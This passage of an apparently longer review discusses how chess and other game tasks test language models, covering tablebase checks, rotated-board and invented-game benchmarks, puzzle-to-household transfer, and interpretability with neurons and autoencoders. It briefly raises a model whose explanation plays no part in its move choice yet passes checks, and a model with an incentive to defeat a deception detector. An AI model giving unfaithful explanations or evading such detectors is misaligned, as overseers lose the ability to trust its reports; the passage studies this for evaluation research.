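Except for Chen and colleagues' work, these studies mostly rely on engine evaluations to decide which moves and plans are good. In small enough endgames, a tablebase could replace those evaluations and make several of the measures fairer. Parfenova's test could then accept every winning move, as with Uzunoğlu and colleagues' puzzles. Kim and colleagues gave credit for matching the engine's line, so a model that predicted an equally good continuation lost reward. A program could instead use the tablebase to check whether each move in the predicted line preserves the game's result.

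A tablebase could also prove or refute some of the most important claims in an explanation. If a model writes that Kd6 is the only winning move because Ke5 allows Ke7 with a draw, the tablebase can check every part of that sentence. It could also check whether a sacrifice wins by force or a defence fails.

Claimed win chances are harder to check. The formula that Kim and colleagues used converts an engine's advantage of two pawns into a win chance of about 68%, but tablebases don't contain such probabilities. A researcher could check whether positions with higher claimed chances are more often wins, but could not judge any single claim of 68% right or wrong. Tablebases also can't be used to check whether a king is "active" or a plan is easy for a human to follow, and they don't cover most of a normal game because there are too many pieces on the board.

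The table cannot be used to check what caused a move. A program could look up Kd6, play it, and attach a true explanation written by someone else. The move and the explanation would both pass every check, even though the explanation played no part in the choice.

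## How far the results carry over

Most of the findings so far come from a single game, and many come from a single small network. To apply to a chatbot, a finding has to hold when the game changes, when the task is no longer a game, and when the network is much larger and has learned from ordinary text. Researchers have tested each of these changes separately, and a finding that holds under one can fail under the next.

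### Changed boards and invented games

A model can do well on chess puzzles just because it has seen millions of them. To test how well a model can do from that exposure alone, Tang (*Generalization or Memorization?*, 2026) trained KinGPT, a network with only 25 million parameters, solely on chess positions and their best moves. The test had 300 new checkmate puzzles with 600 positions in all. A move counted as right if it matched the Lichess solution or if, according to Stockfish, it still forced mate in the required number of moves. Short mates are easy to verify, so this answer key is close to a proved one.

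| Model | Chess training | Right moves | Legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| KinGPT, puzzles only | 13.3 million puzzle positions | 81.7% | 98.5% |
| KinGPT, games only | 54,681 positions from engine games | 2.2% | 28.3% |
| KinGPT, both | 13.4 million positions | 84.6% | 99.5% |
| ChessGPT-Base, 3 billion parameters | Games, puzzles and web text about chess | 27.9% | 83.7% |

The puzzle version trained on 244 times as many positions as the games version, so the gap between 81.7% and 2.2% doesn't show whether skill from games carries over to puzzles. The games version went over its small set thousands of times and still made mostly illegal moves, so it had probably memorised positions without learning how the pieces move. A fair comparison would need millions of game positions.

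KinGPT found the right first move in 70.3% of puzzles on 20 themes. The larger C1-4B, the student model from *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, did so in 48–54%, depending on the source, though on a different sample of puzzles. Tang concludes that pattern-matching largely explains the scores of chess-trained language models. KinGPT can't explain a move or discuss a plan, so its result does show that a model can do well on these puzzles without those abilities. It doesn't show that the larger models lack them. KinGPT also had to generalise to some extent, because Tang kept the test positions out of its puzzle training.

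One published effect was much smaller when Tang repeated the test. In the ChessGPT paper, accuracy rose from 26.5% to 71.4% when the prompt stated how good the position was. Tang found a rise from 27.9% to only 30.5%. Tang's puzzles were harder, since only half the positions were mates in one, but that can't explain the whole gap. If ChessGPT had solved 71.4% of the mates in one and nothing else, it would still have scored about 36%. Differences in the prompts may explain the rest.

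Another kind of test changes how a board looks without changing its value. In chess positions with no pawns and no castling, the rules treat every direction alike, so turning the board by 180 degrees cannot change who wins. It does change the text that a language model reads. Chess programs usually write a position row by row from the top, with capital letters for White's pieces, small letters for Black's and digits for runs of empty squares. With White's king on e1, White's rook on a1 and Black's king on e8, the text is

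4k3/8/8/8/8/8/8/R3K3

and after the turn it is

3K3R/8/8/8/8/8/8/3k4,

which is the same line backwards. White wins both.

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave six general language models 500 such pairs and asked them to evaluate each position. They counted a pair as consistent if the two answers were within three pawns of each other. The check doesn't require knowing the right evaluation, because the rules guarantee that the two values are equal. This guarantee doesn't cover the 223 pairs in which castling was possible before the board was turned. For those, the researchers relied on Stockfish's estimates for the two positions being close.

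Every model failed, with consistency ranging from 1.6% of the pairs for DeepSeek Chat to 10.6% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Swapping left and right reduced consistency much less, and GPT-5.1, DeepSeek Chat and Kimi K2 Turbo were consistent on 71% to 76% of pairs. With ordinary positions described in words instead of the usual notation, consistency ranged from 54.2% to 97.4%.

Many of the failures came from misreading the board. The six models together refused to evaluate 1,367 of the 3,000 rotated positions, compared with 355 before rotation. In 818 of those refusals, the stated reason was that one side had more than one king, which was never true. So the test measures how well models read an unusual line of text as much as how well they understand chess. Describing the rotated boards in words would help separate the two.

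Ranking the models by average error was misleading. GPT-5.1 had by far the largest average error on rotated pairs, about 25 pawns, because it gave ordinary scores to both positions in 366 pairs. The other models refused or announced a forced mate so often that the average excluded most of their failures.

The positions were also strange, since the researchers made them by deleting the pawns from random games. Five of the six models answered without reasoning first. Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned first, but it gave ordinary scores to both positions in only 50 pairs. All six models date from 2025. Their successors play better chess on ordinary boards but may still be unable to read rotated ones.

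Newly invented games remove familiarity more thoroughly. For *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o1 write the rules and code for 1,000 two-player games, then filtered them down to 126. Language models received the rules, the position and a list of legal moves, and played against small networks trained on each game through self-play. GPT-4o won 8.9% of its games and Claude 3.7 Sonnet won 9.5%. The reasoning models won more often, from 31.1% for o3-mini to 36.3% for o1.

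These win rates do not measure a drop in performance from familiar to unfamiliar games, because the study has no familiar game with an equally strong opponent. They also depend on who moves first. In one of the games, players take turns claiming squares on a line of 13, never next to a claimed square, and a player who cannot move loses. The first player can always win by taking the middle square and then copying each of the opponent's moves on the other side. A model that moves second against a perfect opponent will therefore lose, however well it understands the rules. A program could solve a game this small almost instantly, which would let the researchers score each move by its value loss.

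In *Automatically Testing the Out-of-Distribution Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs/AGI Systems*, Vonderlind (2024) tested three models of the time, which did much worse on newly generated grid games than on the familiar game of tic-tac-toe.

More recent models can follow unfamiliar rules well, at least for one move. In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026) gave four general models the rules of 35 games in a formal language, asked for the exact state after a move, and checked the answers against a simulator. Gemini 2.5 Pro got the entire state right 95.6% of the time and Llama 3.3 70B 31.3%. The games include chess and checkers, so some of this accuracy could come from memory. To test for this, they also replaced the names in the rules with random strings or unrelated words, so that a model could not rely on what it already knew about a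 piece called a "rook". They report that three of the four models did well in most settings, and that performance fell as the number of moves grew.

How much performance drops depends on what changes. Reversing the winning rule lowered the scores of Alam's vision-language models by about 15 percentage points on the same pictures, while GPT-5 judged unfamiliar variants of tic-tac-toe more accurately than people new to them. A single figure for "chess ability" would hide most of this variation.

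### From puzzles to household tasks

If models learn something general from games, training on games should help with other work. In *CAST*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-4B, a small general language model, on three single-player puzzles. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets and can get them permanently stuck. In Minesweeper, the player uncovers squares while avoiding hidden mines. In Rush Hour, the player slides cars around a crowded grid to let one of them out.

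Ordinary reinforcement learning gives every move in a game the same credit, based on whether the player solved the puzzle. CAST adds separate credit for each move. If N(s) is the smallest number of moves needed to finish from state s, a move from s to s′ earns

N(s) − N(s′).

A move that brings the solution one step closer earns 1, and a move that makes no progress earns 0. A move that makes the puzzle unsolvable earns −N(s), so ruining a puzzle that was 30 moves from completion would count 30 times as much as a good move. To stop a few such disasters from dominating the training, Wang and colleagues pass the credit through the function

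asinh(x) = ln(x + √(x² + 1)),

which shrinks that ratio to less than 5. They then rescale the result and add a small multiple of it to the ordinary credit.

The solvers vary in exactness. The Rush Hour program works backwards from the solved boards, as in retrograde analysis, and stores the distance to a solution from every state. The Sokoban program uses a weighted search, which is faster but can overestimate the shortest distance. The Minesweeper program calculates the exact probability that each square contains a mine.

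On new puzzles at familiar difficulty levels, the average success rate was 16.6% before training, 44.7% after training without the solver's credit and 62.1% with it. On harder levels, the rates were 5.9%, 18.7% and 28.4%.

The researchers then tested the trained models, without further training, on two other benchmarks described in *Depth Before Breadth* (2026). ALFWorld has 3,827 household tasks, such as heating or cleaning an object, and WebShop simulates online shopping. The untrained model succeeded in 30.2% of the household tasks and 18.8% of the shopping tasks.

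| Puzzle used for training | Household, no solver credit | Household, with solver credit | Shopping, no solver credit | Shopping, with solver credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 37.3% | 38.4% | 17.5% | 23.2% |
| Minesweeper | 35.2% | 33.9% | 18.8% | 25.1% |
| Rush Hour | 18.6% | 41.4% | 13.6% | 19.7% |
| Average | 30.4% | 37.9% | 16.6% | 22.7% |

On average, puzzle training without the solver's credit made almost no difference to household tasks and slightly lowered the success rate on shopping. Models trained with the solver's credit beat the untrained model by 7.7 points on household tasks and 3.9 on shopping. They also beat the best of four other training methods by 5.8 and 4.8 points, respectively.

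The household margin over the same method without solver credit is less solid than it looks, because nearly all of it comes from Rush Hour training, where that method scored well below the untrained model. Another method without a solver reached 40.0% on household tasks after Rush Hour training, close to CAST's 41.4%. On these tasks, the solver seems to prevent poor scores more than it raises the best ones. The shopping gains are more even across the three puzzles. Each score averages only three training runs, and the study used one small model.

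Credit can be somewhat inaccurate and still guide training. When Wang and colleagues replaced the Rush Hour solver with a neural network's estimates, the language model ended up only slightly worse at Rush Hour. Inaccuracy is a bigger problem in evaluation, where errors in the reference answers can cause good moves to be recorded as mistakes.

CAST is evidence that a skill can transfer from puzzles to other tasks, but it doesn't show that research findings transfer too. A probe that works on Sokoban might fail in an online shop, even if the model's planning improves in both. Some findings reverse between domains. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, student size had opposite effects in chess and language.

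### From small networks to large ones

Linear directions, the basis of the best Othello probes and of simple steering, are now standard tools for large language models. One reason is that large networks work partly by adding vectors. Each active neuron in the feed-forward part of a layer adds a fixed vector, scaled by the neuron's activation, to the running total that passes from layer to layer. This is the same operation as steering with h + γw.

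Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether these ready-made vectors are useful for safety work. They chose neurons in open general language models based on what activated each neuron and what it added to the output. Steering the models with these neurons worked about as well as methods that require training. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Similarly, in Othello, a labelled probe detected illegal moves far better than methods without labels.

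A representation can be linear, with concepts combining by addition, without giving each concept a single direction. A discussion in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread separates these two properties. Most existing methods can adapt with little change if some concepts need several dimensions, but researchers would have to start again if concepts did not combine by addition. The Othello results support addition, but they come from one small network and cannot establish it for language in general.

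Anthropic (2023) argued from a one-layer network that neurons are not a natural unit for people to study, and used a sparse autoencoder to find more readable features. Many researchers doubted that the method would work in large models. Anthropic (2024) then extracted features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial chatbot, so the method did scale in that sense.

Scaling autoencoders up to language models revealed a loss of performance that had not been obvious in the game networks. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that when an autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the activations at one layer, a language model usually predicts text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. In Zhang's 6×6 Othello network, inserting the autoencoder hardly affected the prediction of legal moves. But predicting legal moves requires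 much less information than predicting text, so an autoencoder's success in the Othello network is weak evidence that it will work in a language model. Bushnaq's estimate also depends on extrapolating how performance grows with computing power, and it concerns the autoencoders of 2024.

In late 2026, several researchers questioned whether interpreting a network requires an autoencoder. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap revisited three reasons for no longer interpreting networks through their neurons: one neuron responds to unrelated things, representations change between layers, and facts are spread over many neurons.

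The main change was to look at what a neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds to text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and to text about John, the author of the fourth Gospel. The two subjects have little in common, but the neuron contributes the word "John" in both cases. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Facts were spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

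In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that early test networks misled the field. In a 2023 study of a one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for how well a rater could explain it. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the much larger Qwen3-32B have one main job, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. This estimate comes from preliminary checks and depends on how broadly one defines a job. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) supports it with measurements showing that neurons are sparse, predictable and possible to describe briefly. An earlier study, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with autoencoder features.

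Larger networks can seem simpler or more complex depending on whether one counts the share of neurons they need or the number. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each word fragment if their prediction error may rise by at most 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Each neuron may be easier to describe in a large model, but a full account of any one prediction becomes longer.

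Each of these results also depends on the text that researchers feed to the network. testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that interpretability is supposed to help with behaviour nobody anticipated. A neuron that looks simple on ordinary text might do something else on an unusual prompt. Othello researchers can generate random games to look for such cases, but nobody can sample evenly from all possible conversations.

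In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from the long-term aim of breaking networks into parts and describing how they fit together, towards work that can help with safety soon, such as detecting misaligned behaviour that is absent from a model's written reasoning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' text descriptions of activations serve that purpose, but their accuracy is harder to check than that of a board probe. Work on large models has therefore moved towards questions for which exact answers are least often available.

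### What passing or failing on a board is worth

The usual argument for testing tools on games is that a method that cannot recover a known chess position should not be trusted to recover an unknown belief. On this view, failing the test counts heavily against a method, but passing it does little to show that the method can recover beliefs.

Interpretability needs tests that a method can fail, because plausible results are easy to get. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal experiments can produce convincing explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which standard brain-scan analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. Such explanations are easier to expose in board games. Karvonen and colleagues' autoencoders recovered almost nothing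 of the chessboard from an untrained network, and the headroom calculations showed that one Othello probe gave no information beyond a record of who had played where.

A little probability shows when failing tells a researcher more than passing. Let p be the initial probability that a method works on language models, a the chance that a working method passes the board test, and b the chance that a useless one passes. After a pass, the probability that it works is

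pa / (pa + (1 − p)b),

and after a failure it is

p(1 − a) / (p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 − b)).

Suppose p is 50%, a is 95% and b is 60%. A pass raises the probability to 61%, and a failure cuts it to 11%. Here b is high because a board is much easier than language, and a is high on the assumption that a good method will rarely fail on something so simple.

There are good reasons to think b is high. The rules of chess supply a complete list of facts to look for, and every square has one correct label. Careful readers can disagree about whether an answer was evasive, so a probe for evasiveness has no such labels to learn from. Chess moves can be graded because the goal is to win, but a chatbot may have several goals at once, such as being brief, kind and accurate. Othello-GPT also had no incentive to hide the board, while a deception detector has to work on a model that might have an incentive to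 defeat it.

Researchers can build some of these difficulties into games. Kuhn poker gives players a reason to mislead, and in MetaOthello a network had to work out which of two sets of rules applied. Such features lower b because a useless method is less likely to pass, which makes a pass stronger evidence. The lack of a complete list of concepts is harder to reproduce, since a game's designer has to write its rules down.

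The value of *a*, the probability that a good method passes on the toy, is less certain than it looks. If good methods fail on toys 30% of the time for reasons peculiar to the toy, *a* falls to 70%. With the other numbers unchanged, a failure then lowers the probability that the method is good only from 50% to 43%, and a pass raises it only to 54%.

Linear probes seemed unable to recover Othello-GPT's board state until Nanda and colleagues changed the labels, and the number of board facts that autoencoders detected depended heavily on their settings. Anyone who had rejected either method after its first test would have drawn a conclusion that was wrong or much too strong.

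Cammarata describes a larger mistake of this kind. InceptionV1, an image network that early interpretability researchers studied closely, had almost no readable neurons in its last layer. Researchers took this as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together when they have too few neurons. Cammarata attributes the unreadable neurons to a design that made the deeper layers learn badly. With later improvements to the design, but the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. If this is right, a fault in one test network helped lead the field to focus on autoencoders for years.

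A toy model can also do poorly because of its training data. The Othello model trained on championship games scored zero on Vafa and colleagues' compression test. That is a good reason for caution about that model, but weak evidence about networks trained on far more varied data.

A failure should count heavily against a method only after someone has looked for the cause. Researchers can change one suspected cause at a time, such as the labels, the width of the network or the number of training games, and see whether the failure disappears. If it persists through all of these changes, a is probably high and the method itself is probably at fault. Small game networks are well suited to these tests because retraining them takes little compute, whereas nobody is likely to retrain a commercial chatbot ten times to find out why a probe failed.
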